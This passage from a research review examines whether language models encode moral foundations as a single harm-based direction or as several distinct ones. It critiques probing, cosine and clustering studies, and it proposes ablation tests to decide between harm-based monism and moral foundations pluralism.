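Low cosines are weak evidence for pluralism for a related reason. Any two directions in so large a space are nearly at right angles by default, so the difference between the loyalty and care directions doesn't require a special theory of morality. If anything, a theory is needed to explain why they are somewhat similar.

### How the contrast set can fix the answer

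A researcher who wants to isolate what is distinctive about loyalty might compare disloyal acts with violations of all the other foundations. As with disloyalty and cruelty in the toy example, this removes whatever the foundations have in common. Subtracting the mean of the other directions from $d_i$ gives

$$d_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} d_j = \sqrt{1-c}\left(u_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} u_j\right).$$

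The shared vector $s$ cancels because every foundation contains the same amount of it. The factor $\sqrt{1-c}$ changes only the length of the result, so it doesn't affect cosines. With six foundations, each vector in the large brackets has a squared length of 1.2, and any two have a dot product of −0.24, so their cosine is −0.2. For $k$ foundations, the cosine is $-1/(k-1)$, whatever the value of $c$.

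| Shared fraction $c$ | Angle between two foundations | First principal component | Cosine after subtracting the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 0.17 | −0.20 |
| 0.25 | 76° | 0.38 | −0.20 |
| 0.50 | 60° | 0.58 | −0.20 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.96 | −0.20 |

A nearly collapsed model and a fully isolated one would give the same cosine. The subtraction guarantees this result, so the last column alone is not evidence that the foundations are distinct or slightly opposed. Directions computed this way always sum to zero, so if they are equally long, their average cosine must be $-1/(k-1)$, whether or not the specific vectors are at right angles.

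The same value appears in work on other concepts. *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2026) assumes it in a mathematical model of concept hierarchies, where $b$ specific concepts have cosines of $-1/(b-1)$ when measured from the general concept above them. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* reports an average cosine of about −0.30 between related concepts after subtracting the general concept. Subtracting "mammal" from "dog" and "cat" leaves only what distinguishes them, so a negative cosine here does not mean that dogs and cats are opposites.

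The contrast set can also create a shared part where there was none. Suppose a researcher compares six unrelated concepts with the same set of neutral sentences, and the neutral sentences are drier in style than the sentences about the concepts. The difference in style then becomes part of all six directions. If this shared part has the same length as each concept's specific part, the cosine between any two directions will be 0.5. When Reblitz-Richardson compared six non-moral concepts with a single neutral set, the average cosine was 0.53. Pairing each sentence with its own neutral counterpart avoids most of this problem.

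Yu and colleagues mainly compare moral violations with breaches of social convention, which preserves whatever distinguishes moral wrongs in general. This comparison also suits the dispute quite well, because a man who spits in his own soup supplies all of Schein and Gray's ingredients of moral judgment except harm. If the monists are right, subtracting cases like his should leave mostly harm. When Yu and colleagues compare one foundation directly with another, they can measure how far apart the two are but not what they share.

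### Where the predictions differ

Cosines describe how a model arranges its moral concepts, but not which of them it uses to calculate an act's wrongness. Suppose two models have identical directions, with $c = 0.25$. One calculates wrongness only from an act's position along $s$. The other ignores $s$ and adds up the act's positions along all the specific vectors. Let the activation for a disloyal act be the loyalty direction and the activation for a cruel act be the care direction.

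In the model that uses the shared part, both acts have a wrongness of 0.5. Removing $s$ reduces both to zero, while removing the part specific to loyalty changes neither. In the model that uses the specific parts, both acts have a wrongness of 0.87. Removing $s$ changes neither, while removing the part specific to loyalty reduces only the disloyal act to zero. Removing either part would therefore distinguish the two models, but measuring cosines could not.

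Real models are more complicated, and three complications affect what the theories predict.

A direction that all the moral foundations share might represent badness in general rather than harm. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that some language models conflate different kinds of good, such as moral, grammatical and economic good. Monism is right about the model only if the shared direction tracks how harmful an act seems, even among acts that are equally unpleasant and strange.

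When asked whether an act is wrong, the model also has to combine whatever considerations it represents into a single "yes" or "no" in its later layers. Removing the direction for that verdict would weaken every moral judgment, even in a model that represents five moral concerns separately. A monist therefore needs to show that removing a direction for harm has the same effect, using a direction that researchers found without asking about wrongness.

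A monist can explain why removing only a model's representation of loyalty would make it rate disloyal acts as less wrong. If the model no longer detects that an ambassador has betrayed the country, it may also fail to detect that anyone was hurt. But a monist can't easily explain a model that rates the ambassador's act as less wrong than before but just as harmful. Researchers therefore have to measure the model's ratings of both harm and wrongness after each change.

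The theories also differ, less sharply, about how the foundations should group. We can add moral foundations theory's individualizing and binding groups to the formula by giving each group a vector $b$ of its own:

$$d_i = \sqrt{c}\,s + \sqrt{g}\,b + \sqrt{1-c-g}\,u_i.$$

Two foundations in the same group then have a cosine of $c + g$, and two in different groups have a cosine of $c$. With $c = 0.2$ and $g = 0.1$, the cosine between care and fairness would be 0.3, and the cosine between care and loyalty would be 0.2.

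A monist could also expect violations to cluster by who the victim usually is. Unfairness and cruelty mostly hurt particular people, while disloyalty and disobedience hurt groups and their leaders. Moral foundations theory predicts the same pairs, so finding them would do little to decide between the theories. Sanctity is a better test because the victims of sanctity violations are often God or a soul. A monist might therefore expect sanctity to stand apart, whereas moral foundations theory places it with loyalty and authority.

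| Test | Harm-based monism | Pluralism, as in moral foundations theory |
|---|---|---|
| See what the shared part tracks | Rated harm, even among equally strange and unpleasant acts | General disapproval, or several partial overlaps |
| Remove a harm direction learned from cruel acts | Every kind of wrong seems less wrong | Cruel acts seem less wrong, but impure and disloyal ones change much less |
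| Remove the part specific to loyalty | Disloyal acts seem less wrong only if they also seem less harmful | Disloyal acts seem less wrong even if they seem just as harmful |
| Compare cruel and impure acts with equal ratings for harm, strangeness and unpleasantness | About equally wrong | Can differ in wrongness |
| Group the foundations | By the usual victim, perhaps with sanctity apart | Care with fairness; loyalty with authority and sanctity |

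### A decisive test

Researchers would first need better scenarios to decide between these predictions for a particular model. Existing scenarios differ in how serious the violations are as well as in what kind they are. In *MM-MoralBench* (2024), a set of moral scenarios for models that process both images and text, people rated wrongness from 0 to 4. Violations of loyalty averaged 1.99 and violations of authority 2.34, while violations of sanctity had the highest average. A direction computed from such scenarios might separate mild wrongs from serious ones and have little to do with loyalty or sanctity.

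The set would therefore need mild and serious violations of each foundation, and ordinary and strange ones. Boots has already written strange harms, but the set would also need ordinary violations of purity, perhaps swearing in a church. People would rate every act for wrongness, harm, strangeness and unpleasantness, and the researchers would select acts so that the foundations matched on severity and strangeness. They would also write a neutral version of each sentence. Harm should vary within each foundation so that the researchers can separate its effect from the foundation's.

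The model would then rate the same acts for wrongness and for harm in separate prompts, so that one answer couldn't influence the other. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) similarly uses separate questions about wrongness, punishment, harm, consequences and intention for stories about harm, fairness and purity. Base models often don't answer questions directly, but researchers can average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, as Yu and colleagues do. A strong correlation between the two ratings would not be enough to show that the model's wrongness ratings depend on harm, because the model could be inferring harm from wrongness. Dyadic completion creates the same difficulty in studies of people.

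Next, the researchers would look for a direction $v$, of length 1, along which cruel acts vary with their rated harm. They would use only cruel acts for this, and compare acts that people had rated about equally wrong, so that $v$ didn't simply represent the verdict. They would then remove it from the activations for every kind of act:

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v.$$

Monism predicts that the model will now rate disloyal and impure acts as less wrong, roughly in proportion to how harmful it had rated them. Pluralism predicts that the ratings will change most for cruel acts and much less for acts the model rates as wrong for other reasons.

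Removing any direction can disturb a model, so the researchers would need to repeat the procedure with random directions that change the activations by the same amount. They would also need to repeat it with a direction for unpleasantness without wrongdoing, computed from sentences about storms or illness, to check that they had not just made everything seem less bad. If the judgments did not change after the harm direction was removed, they should train a new probe to see whether it could still detect harm in the activations. If it could, the model might have kept using information about harm that the procedure had missed, and the result would not count against monism.

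The experiment would end by removing the part specific to each foundation in turn. The researchers would need to find one change that impairs judgments of loyalty but spares judgments of care, and another that does the reverse. The first result alone might only mean that loyalty is easier to disrupt. If each foundation could fail alone while ratings of harm stayed the same, harm-based monism would be wrong about that model.

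Researchers should run these tests on base models as well as instruction-tuned ones, because developers train chatbots to avoid harm. *CORDA* (2026) tested models on dilemmas with instructions to sacrifice one person to save five. The models followed the instructions more readily when the sacrifice involved pulling a lever than when it involved a transplant. The paper suggests that an apparent moral principle in such models may be a trained reaction to harm. If removing harm weakened every moral judgment in a tuned model but not in its base version, the most likely explanation would be the developer's training.

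## Probing for one moral direction or several

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) were the first researchers to look for a moral direction in a transformer language model, and they found a single one. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, they used a version of BERT that turns each sentence into one vector. They put verbs into questions such as "Should I lie?", averaged the vectors over ten wordings, and ran a principal component analysis. They took a phrase's position along the first component as its moral score, from −1 to 1. "Killing people" scored −1.0, "killing time" 0.4 and "greeting my friend" 0.8. The scores correlated at 0.78 with the yes-or-no answers of 29 people in Darmstadt, and at 0.79 with those of 234 people online. The second and third components did not correlate with people's answers.

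But this method would probably have found one main axis no matter how BERT represented morality. Principal component analysis finds the line along which the examples differ most, and the researchers had picked examples from two extremes. Their supplement lists 64 verbs: 24 mostly pleasant or kind, such as "cuddle" and "thank", 24 mostly violent or dishonest, such as "torture" and "slander", and 16 others. The first component accounted for 25.6% of the variation among these verbs. When the researchers drew three sets of common verbs at random, it accounted for only 14% to 15%, and its correlation with people's answers fell to 0.64, 0.60 and −0.01. A different sentence encoder had no clear single direction. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022), which applied the method to other languages, also found that the results depended on the kind of sentence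 embedding.

Schramowski and colleagues needed only one axis because they wanted a score that could steer another model away from toxic text, not a count of moral concepts. Because they did not label the verbs by type of moral wrong, they could not have found separate directions for cruelty and betrayal. The axis may also not be specifically moral, since "relax" and "enjoy" are pleasant rather than virtuous.

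### Six probes on three models

Reblitz-Richardson looked for several directions by training a separate probe for each of six foundations, including liberty. The study used three base models from the research institute Ai2. Two were ordinary models with about 1 billion and 7 billion weights. The third was a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has 64 small sub-networks and uses only eight for each token.

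Each foundation had 40 pairs of a moral sentence and a matching neutral one, 32 for training the probe and eight for testing it. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 1,200 candidate pairs from handwritten examples, and automatic checks narrowed them to 240. Every probe classified all 16 of its test sentences correctly in at least one layer. With so few test sentences, a probe's true accuracy could be as low as 79%, but the probes' directions matter more here than their accuracy.

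These are the cosines between the six directions at layer 7 of the 1-billion-weight model:

| | Care | Fairness | Liberty | Loyalty | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.26 | | | | |
| Liberty | 0.22 | 0.24 | | | |
| Loyalty | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.32 | | |
| Authority | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.33 | |
| Sanctity | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

The average is 0.26 and every pair is positive, which is integration in Reblitz-Richardson's terms. Across layers, the average ranged from 0.22 to 0.27 in this model, 0.19 to 0.24 in the larger one, and 0.22 to 0.29 in the mixture-of-experts model.

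The true cosines are probably higher than the measured ones. Reblitz-Richardson retrained each probe 200 times on random resamples of its training pairs, and from layer 6 onwards the new directions had an average cosine of about 0.8 with the original. If the original directions match the true ones about that well, the true average is about 0.4 rather than 0.26. But the resamples reuse the same 32 pairs, so resampling can't detect errors that come from the choice of sentences.

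### What the comparisons rule out

The six non-moral probes, which covered sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic, had an average cosine of 0.013. This shows that training probes on matched pairs does not by itself make their directions similar. It also counts against the possibility that probes separating any kind of striking text from neutral text have similar directions, whether or not the text is about morality.

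With one shared set of neutral sentences, the average for non-moral concepts rose to 0.53, about twice the figure for the moral foundations. Each moral sentence has its own neutral counterpart, but this pairing may not cancel every difference of style, because one language model wrote all the sentences and could have given the moral ones a common tone.

Another weakness of the comparison with 0.013 is that tense and topic are unrelated, whereas care and loyalty are both moral concerns. Six kinds of food or sport might also have directions with a cosine of 0.26, so a set of related non-moral concepts would have been a fairer comparison.

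Reblitz-Richardson also reports that the directions have five "effective dimensions" in every layer, meaning that five principal components are needed to account for at least 90% of the variation among them. But five is the maximum once the analysis subtracts the average direction, so it is not evidence for five or six separate concepts. The probes reached five even before the model was trained, when their accuracy was at chance. The first component's share of the variation, about 38%, adds no information beyond the average cosine.

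### No clear grouping

Reblitz-Richardson used hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar directions or clusters, to look for moral foundations theory's individualizing and binding groups. Reblitz-Richardson counted liberty as individualizing, along with care and fairness. The predicted groups did not appear in any layer of the three models.

A statistical test also found no significant support for the predicted grouping, but it could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. The test compares the predicted grouping with every other way of dividing six moral foundations into two groups of three. There are only ten ways in total, so the p-value would have been 0.10 even if the predicted grouping had fitted best. In the smallest model, the p-values ranged from 0.40 to 0.80, and the predicted grouping never ranked higher than fourth.

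The choice to count liberty as individualizing explains much of this failure. Graham and colleagues' original individualizing group contained only care and fairness. At layer 7, loyalty first merges with authority, then liberty joins them, care merges with fairness, and sanctity joins the loyalty cluster. Without liberty, the two clusters match the theory's original groups exactly. The cosines in the table average 0.28 within those groups and 0.24 between them. Of the ten ways to divide the five original foundations into a pair and a trio, only one, which puts care with sanctity, fits better. This is far too little data to confirm the theory's grouping, but the results count against that grouping less than the clustering of all six foundations suggests.

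Care and sanctity were in the same cluster in 10 of the smallest model's 16 layers. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that both concern protecting something vulnerable, either a person or a sacred thing. Harm-based monists would welcome that explanation, but the cosines don't support it well. The pair's cosine is 0.23 at layer 7, which is below the average for all pairs, and it is also below average in the first and last layers. Care and sanctity probably cluster together because neither is very similar to the other foundations, rather than because they are similar to each other. Liberty and authority are much closer, perhaps because sentences about oppression and disobedience both involve people in power.

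Reblitz-Richardson also clustered the moral sentences' activations in the 7-billion-weight model without using the foundation labels. The clusters barely matched the foundations, scoring at most 0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. So although a trained probe can pick out the loyalty sentences, loyalty is not one of the main ways the sentences differ. Reblitz-Richardson thinks the clusters reflect a moral component that the foundations share, but this seems unlikely because every sentence in the analysis was moral, and a component present in all of them would not separate them into clusters. The clusters were weak, and subject matter or phrasing could explain them.

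Reblitz-Richardson also added random noise to the activations until the probes failed. Within each model, the differences between foundations in how much noise their probes withstood were too small to be reliable. If care were the basic moral concept and the others derived from it, we might have expected its probe to withstand the most noise, although monism does not strictly require this.

### How the directions develop in training

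Ai2 publishes copies of the smallest model saved at intervals early in its training. Reblitz-Richardson computed the six directions for 37 of them, covering the first 36,000 steps.

| Training step | Average cosine | Average probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 73% |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 87% |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 97% |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 96–98% |

The directions became more alike over the first 5,000 steps and then slowly moved apart. Part of the early rise may be an artifact, because a probe that barely beats chance gives a noisy direction, and noise lowers the cosine similarity between directions. But noise doesn't easily explain the later decline, since probe accuracy had stopped changing by then.

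One interpretation is that the model first learns a crude signal common to all moral wrongs and later distinguishes between kinds of wrong. This would not settle the dispute between monists and pluralists, because the signal could represent either harm or just badness in general.

### Moral dilemmas

If a model represents care and authority separately, its representation of a conflict between them might combine the two. Reblitz-Richardson tested this with 300 dilemmas that Claude also wrote, 20 for each of the 15 pairs of foundations. In one dilemma between care and authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. For each pair, Reblitz-Richardson trained a new probe to distinguish the dilemmas from matched neutral sentences.

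Two foundation directions define a plane. On average, about 12% of a dilemma direction's squared length lay in the plane of its own two foundations, measured at each pair's best layer. The share was 4% for planes defined by two unrelated foundations, and would be about 0.1% for a random direction. The dilemma directions therefore partly reflect their particular foundations, beyond what all moral directions share. Dilemmas with one foundation in common also had more similar directions than dilemmas with none (average cosines of 0.27 and 0.20 at the layer with the largest difference).

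The other 88% is harder to interpret. Reblitz-Richardson argues that it represents the conflict itself, and that the model represents both competing moral claims instead of settling on a verdict. The evidence is that the two foundations contribute about equally to the part of each dilemma direction that lies in their plane. But the probes were trained only to distinguish dilemmas from neutral text, not dilemmas the model would settle in favor of care from those it would settle in favor of authority, so they could not have detected a verdict.

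Much of the 88% may have nothing to do with morality. The dilemmas read like short stories, while the single-foundation sentences are plain statements, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that this probably accounts for some of the difference. Each dilemma probe also had only 16 training pairs, so some of its direction must be noise.

Reblitz-Richardson ran a few preliminary tests of whether the 7-billion-weight model uses the foundation directions. Removing one foundation's direction disrupted the model's continuations of text about that foundation more than its continuations of other text. However, Reblitz-Richardson did not compare this with the effect of removing a random direction, and does not claim that the result shows what the model relies on.

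### The replication on published vignettes

All these results depend on sentences that Claude wrote. Claude's training data almost certainly included discussions of moral foundations theory, so its sentences about loyalty may be textbook examples of what psychologists mean by loyalty. To check whether the findings held for text that Claude had not written, Reblitz-Richardson repeated part of the analysis with 30 of Clifford and colleagues' Moral Foundations Vignettes, choosing the five for each foundation that people had most reliably assigned to it.

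The average cosine between the six vignette directions was positive and reached 0.62 in one layer of the 7-billion-weight model. Reblitz-Richardson's own sentences gave 0.41 with the same method. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the higher figure to having only five vignettes per foundation, but independent random errors would normally make the directions less similar. A likelier explanation is that all the foundations were contrasted with the same neutral sentences this time, an arrangement that also gave unrelated concepts a cosine of 0.53. The positive cosines are therefore poor evidence that the vignettes share anything moral.

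A more serious problem is that the two sets of sentences give different directions for the same foundation. The direction computed from the vignettes had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.21 with the one computed from Claude's sentences (0.17 for loyalty, for example). These figures are well above chance, but they are lower than the typical cosine between the directions for *different* foundations within either set. So each direction seems to depend at least as much on who wrote the sentences, and how, as on which foundation they illustrate.

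To show that the loyalty directions represent loyalty, Reblitz-Richardson would need to find that the loyalty direction in one set resembles the loyalty direction in the other more than it resembles the care or authority directions. The paper gives cosines only between matching foundations, so the agreement between the two sets could come entirely from a component common to all six.

All three models also come from Ai2 and were trained on similar text. Their agreement shows that size and architecture make little difference, but it does not show that a model trained on different text would represent morality in the same way.

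### Harm, negative feeling or moral relevance

Even if the shared component is real, it might not represent harm. A sentence about someone betraying a friend differs from a neutral sentence in that someone gets hurt, the event is unpleasant, and a moral question arises. Violations of all six foundations could share any of these features.

If the component represented harm, it would support harm-based monism, at least for these models. If it represented negative feeling, a sentence about a flood should also activate it, and the component would tell us little about morality. If it only marked text as morally relevant, it would be consistent with both theories, since both treat disloyalty and cruelty as moral matters.

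Reblitz-Richardson's non-moral probes can't distinguish between these possibilities. Only one of the probes, sentiment, concerned feeling, and testing whether emotional concepts share a direction requires at least two of them. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this gap and proposes a control that would fill it, using emotional but non-moral sentences with matched neutral counterparts, but did not run it.

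There is good reason to suspect that language models represent a general contrast between good and bad. Psychologists have known since the 1950s that when people rate words on many scales, such as soft to hard or beautiful to ugly, three dimensions account for most of the variation. The most important is evaluation, or how good or bad something seems. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, found a similar structure in the vectors that language models use to represent individual tokens before any processing. Three dimensions preserved 40% to 55% of the variation across 28 scales, including kind to cruel.

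The pattern also appears deeper in the network. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) computed directions for 32 such scales in the middle layers of two Llama models. The first three components accounted for more than 45% of the variation among the directions in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger one. If the directions had been unrelated, any three components would have accounted for about 9%. The first component corresponded closely to good versus bad, so six moral directions could have positive cosines with one another just because they all point partly towards "bad".

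Models also seem to use a general axis of this kind when they make judgments. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, asked a chatbot model whether it supported 175 statements about values, such as that abortion should be legal. They took the main axis along which its activations varied and measured where individual words fell on it. These positions correlated at 0.96 with the words' positions on an axis for pleasant and unpleasant words. But the main axis also correlated at 0.995 with one for true and false statements about alphabetical order, so it may represent agreement, or the answer the model is about to give. Reblitz-Richardson's models were only reading sentences, so this axis may not be the one the foundations share.

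In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) separate moral badness from other kinds of badness more carefully. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ by only a few words. Some pairs involved morality, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Others involved prudence, manners, taste or evidence, such as greeting or avoiding the host of a party. Five people who did not know the study's purpose checked that the second group hardly involved morality.

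In each of 14 models, the researchers computed one direction from acceptable and unacceptable moral acts and another from the non-moral pairs. The cosine similarity between the two directions ranged from 0.72 to 0.94. Adding the non-moral direction to the activations made every model judge moral acts more favorably. So if six kinds of moral wrong share a component, that component could represent badness by any standard, not just moral badness.

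The same study suggests that moral relevance is distinct from how good or bad something is. When the models completed a phrase such as "mocking a crying child is a matter of", the standard to which they gave the highest probability matched the human annotators' choice 81% to 92% of the time. Liga and colleagues also computed a direction from the difference between moral and non-moral phrases. Adding it made the models more likely to call a matter moral, but it also lowered their evaluations of every kind of phrase, not only moral ones. Since Reblitz-Richardson contrasts moral sentences with neutral ones, the shared component could easily mix moral relevance with badness.

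Some of the study's results are consistent with a role for harm. The researchers wrote pairs of scenarios in which only the victim differed, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or without fastening your own. In 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, the models reacted more strongly when the danger was to someone else, and they never reacted less strongly. Similarly, Pratt and colleagues found that people moralized health mainly when they thought poor health harmed others. But pluralists also expect harm to others to matter, and the seatbelt scenarios don't test whether a model must represent disloyalty as harmful to judge it wrong.

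Even moral and grammatical badness overlap in some models. *Value Entanglement* reports that Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop a grammar score of −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10, while a sentence about paying for clean water in villages got 9.29. Bad grammar hardly affected the model's moral ratings. This makes it less likely that moral ratings merely reflect a general signal that something is wrong with a text, although the ratings may still conflate immorality with unpleasantness.

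*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that adding positive emotion to a situation made most models rate it as more acceptable, and that adding negative emotion had the opposite effect. Only one of the human annotators showed the full pattern. A direction computed from a model's moral judgments may therefore reflect emotion more than we would expect from people's judgments.

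Removing a direction for unpleasantness and checking whether the foundations still resemble one another might not work, because emotional information evidently lies along many directions. In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026), researchers removed a direction for positive and negative emotion from the activations of Qwen3-4B, but a retrained probe could still detect sentiment almost as well as before. Its score fell only from 0.909 to 0.907, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

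It would be safer to use matched sentences, for example by comparing each wrong with an equally unpleasant misfortune that is nobody's fault. Yu and colleagues take a step towards this by using breaches of convention as a contrast, since bad manners are often unpleasant too.

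## How the foundations group and divide inside models

Reblitz-Richardson studied three models from one institute, using sentences written by another language model. Yu and colleagues tested whether moral directions also appear in larger and more varied models, and whether those directions identify the moral language of ordinary people. Their seven base models and seven tuned versions came from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families and ranged from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

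The researchers started with the Moral Foundations Vignettes and used the language model gpt-5-mini to write more in the same style, until they had over 200 for each foundation and as many for breaches of social convention. In a survey, 39 people, mainly graduate students, rated the acts in the new vignettes about as wrong as those in the originals (3.31 and 3.45 on a scale from 1 to 5). The researchers computed a direction for each foundation in every layer by contrasting that foundation's vignettes with the social convention vignettes.

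They then gave the models posts from the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus, in which human annotators had marked the moral concerns each post expressed. They kept only posts with a single, confident label. If the loyalty direction represents loyalty, posts about loyalty should lie further along it than non-moral posts.

The measure was a standardized distance, roughly the gap between the two groups' average positions divided by the typical spread within a group. If loyalty posts average 3 along the direction, non-moral posts average 2, and each group has a standard deviation of 4, the distance is 0.25.

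### Weak separation from social convention

All 35 combinations of base model and foundation showed some separation, so the models had learned these directions from ordinary text before they were trained as assistants. But the distances ranged only from 0.16 to 0.71. In the median base model, a random authority post lay further along the authority direction than a random non-moral post 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For loyalty, the figure was 56%.

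Even these figures slightly overstate the separation, because the researchers reported the layer where it was greatest, after excluding layers in which the moral posts lay on the wrong side of the non-moral ones. In the base version of the smaller Llama model, they excluded a third of the layers.

This was a hard test, though, because the directions came from single sentences in a fixed style, and a Reddit post may express a moral concern in very different words. In Reblitz-Richardson's easier test on Claude's dilemmas, the foundation directions ranked the moral text above its neutral counterpart more than 90% of the time, but Claude had written both the dilemmas and the sentences used to derive the directions. A direction that beats chance by six to eleven percentage points can't show that the models' encoding of moral concepts has the same structure as human judgment, so Yu and colleagues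 go too far when they call it "isomorphic to human judgment".

The effect of instruction tuning varied by model. It increased the distance for care by 0.35 in the smaller Llama model and for sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral, but reduced the distances for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B, by 0.09 to 0.34. The larger Llama model barely changed. Some of the decreases may come from the method, because the researchers compared each pair of models at the layer where the base version had done best. This puts the tuned version at a disadvantage, which also makes the increases more convincing. Tuning made the Llama directions more consistent, cutting the share of layers with the wrong order from 33% to 4% in the smaller model and from 25% to 3% in the larger. Given these mixed results, a developer can't assume that a direction from a base model works equally well in the tuned version.

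### Which foundations lie close together

A direction can separate a foundation from social convention without separating it from the other foundations. If moral wrongs differed from bad manners only in being more harmful, all five directions would be the same harm direction, and each would still separate posts about its own foundation from non-moral ones.

Yu and colleagues also compared the foundations with one another. To compare loyalty with authority, for example, they computed a direction from vignettes about the two, then measured how far apart the loyalty posts and authority posts lay along it. They found three patterns, which only partly match moral foundations theory's individualizing and binding groups.

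| Pattern | Models | What the theory's groups predict |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctity lies far from the other foundations | 12 of 14 | Sanctity close to loyalty and authority |
| Fairness lies nearer to authority than to care | 12 of 14 | Fairness nearer to care |
| Loyalty and authority nearly coincide (distances of 0.06 to 0.27) | 14 of 14 | Loyalty close to authority |

In the tuned version of the smaller Llama model, sanctity and authority were 0.82 apart, but loyalty and authority only 0.07. If the scores follow bell curves, the direction would correctly order a random pair of sanctity and authority posts about 72% of the time, but a random pair of loyalty and authority posts only about 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

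So the foundations form roughly three clusters: care, sanctity, and a group containing fairness, loyalty and authority. Reblitz-Richardson's cosines show much the same arrangement at layer 7 of the smallest model. Again, loyalty and authority were the most similar pair, fairness was closer to authority than to care, and care and sanctity were the least like the rest, though sanctity was fairly close to authority. The two studies used different models, sentences and measures, so their agreement makes it unlikely that the arrangement is an artifact of either one.

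One possible reason fairness groups with authority is that the fairness vignettes are mostly about people who get more than they are due, such as the boy who skips the line because his friend works there, and such people also break rules. Similarly, among Atari and colleagues' American participants, proportionality clustered with the binding foundations and equality with care. If the vignettes had described unequal incomes instead of cheating, fairness might have been closer to care.

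The isolation of sanctity is slightly easier for monists to explain. They could expect it if violations cluster by their usual victim, but then fairness should lie near care. Sanctity may also stand apart because texts about corpses, sex and filth use distinctive words, or because the sanctity vignettes are stranger than the others, a confound that Gray and Keeney found in studies of people.

Loyalty and authority may also appear close for a technical reason. A vignette about loyalty might feature an ambassador, and one about authority a boss. If the direction separating loyalty from authority partly represents the difference between ambassadors and bosses, it will not help sort Reddit posts that mention neither, even if the model can tell betrayal from disobedience. Training a probe on the posts themselves would test this explanation.

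### Virtues and vices

All the vignettes describe violations, so they can't show whether a model's authority direction represents disobedience specifically or the topic of authority in general. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, studied both the virtue and the vice of each foundation in 23 models. They used 16,135 everyday actions from a collection in which crowd workers had judged each action's morality and the foundation it concerned. They subtracted the average activation over all the actions from each action's activation, then averaged the results for the clearest examples of each virtue and each vice.

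If a model represents obeying and disobeying as opposites, the cosine between the two averages should be negative.

| Virtue and vice | Average cosine | Models with a positive cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Authority and subversion | 0.65 | 21 of 23 |
| Care and harm | 0.31 | 18 of 23 |
| Fairness and cheating | −0.29 | 4 of 23 |
| Loyalty and betrayal | −0.56 | 2 of 23 |
| Sanctity and degradation | −0.75 | 0 of 23 |

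A simple model shows what these numbers could mean. Suppose the average for a virtue is $tT + vV$ and the average for the matching vice is $tT - vV$. Here $T$ is a topic they share, $V$ runs from bad to good, both have length 1, and they are at right angles. The cosine between the two averages is then

$$\frac{t^2 - v^2}{t^2 + v^2}.$$

For authority, a cosine of 0.65 means that $t^2$ is about 4.7 times $v^2$. The models would mostly represent that an action concerns authority, and less whether the action respects or defies it. For sanctity, a cosine of −0.75 means that $v^2$ is seven times $t^2$. The calculation assumes that a virtue and its vice share a topic, which is doubtful for sanctity because pious acts and disgusting ones may have little in common.

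Li and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict how strongly each action belonged to each of the ten categories. The best model's probe accounted for only 26% of the variation. The near-perfect probes in the previous section had an easier task, which was to tell a moral sentence from a neutral one. Each rating here also came from a single crowd worker, so much of the variation may be noise that no probe could predict.

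### Features within a foundation

Yu and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to look for smaller pieces within each foundation, in every fourth layer of four of their models. In the two tuned models, the autoencoder had about 131,000 features, of which 64 were active on any one token. From each layer studied, they took the ten features closest to each foundation's direction and had GPT-5.1 label them. Three psychology experts and two computer science students checked the features that GPT-5.1 had assigned to a foundation and corrected about 8% of them.

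The paper's tables list 68 such features.

| Model | Care | Authority | Fairness | Sanctity | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 10 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 10 | 12 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | 9 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B, base | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

According to the paper, care in the tuned Llama model divides into physical suffering and emotional distress, and authority into government regulation and roles in a hierarchy. The authority examples support this division, since one feature responds to official safety guidelines and another to descriptions of who reports to whom in a company. But the paper's table lists the feature cited for emotional distress under authority, as "Organizational management systems, methods, and processes". Qwen2.5-7B provides better examples of care dividing, with separate features for bullying, definitions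 of compassion, and medical explanations of injuries.

Many of the features seem to have little to do with morality. One of the care features in Qwen2.5-7B responds to descriptions of low-calorie food, and one of the authority features in Llama responds to job titles such as "assistant professor". These subjects seem to come up often alongside care and authority, as we would expect if the foundation directions partly represent subject matter.

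The lack of loyalty features is harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues think their sample of 50,000 web documents contained too few clear cases of loyalty. That is plausible, although the same documents were enough to identify 32 care features. Features close to the loyalty direction may instead have been listed under authority, since the two directions nearly coincide in these models. The tables sort features by the label GPT-5.1 chose and don't show which foundation's direction each one matched. The researchers changed the models' answers about loyalty by steering with the features closest to its direction, so those features evidently carry some relevant information.

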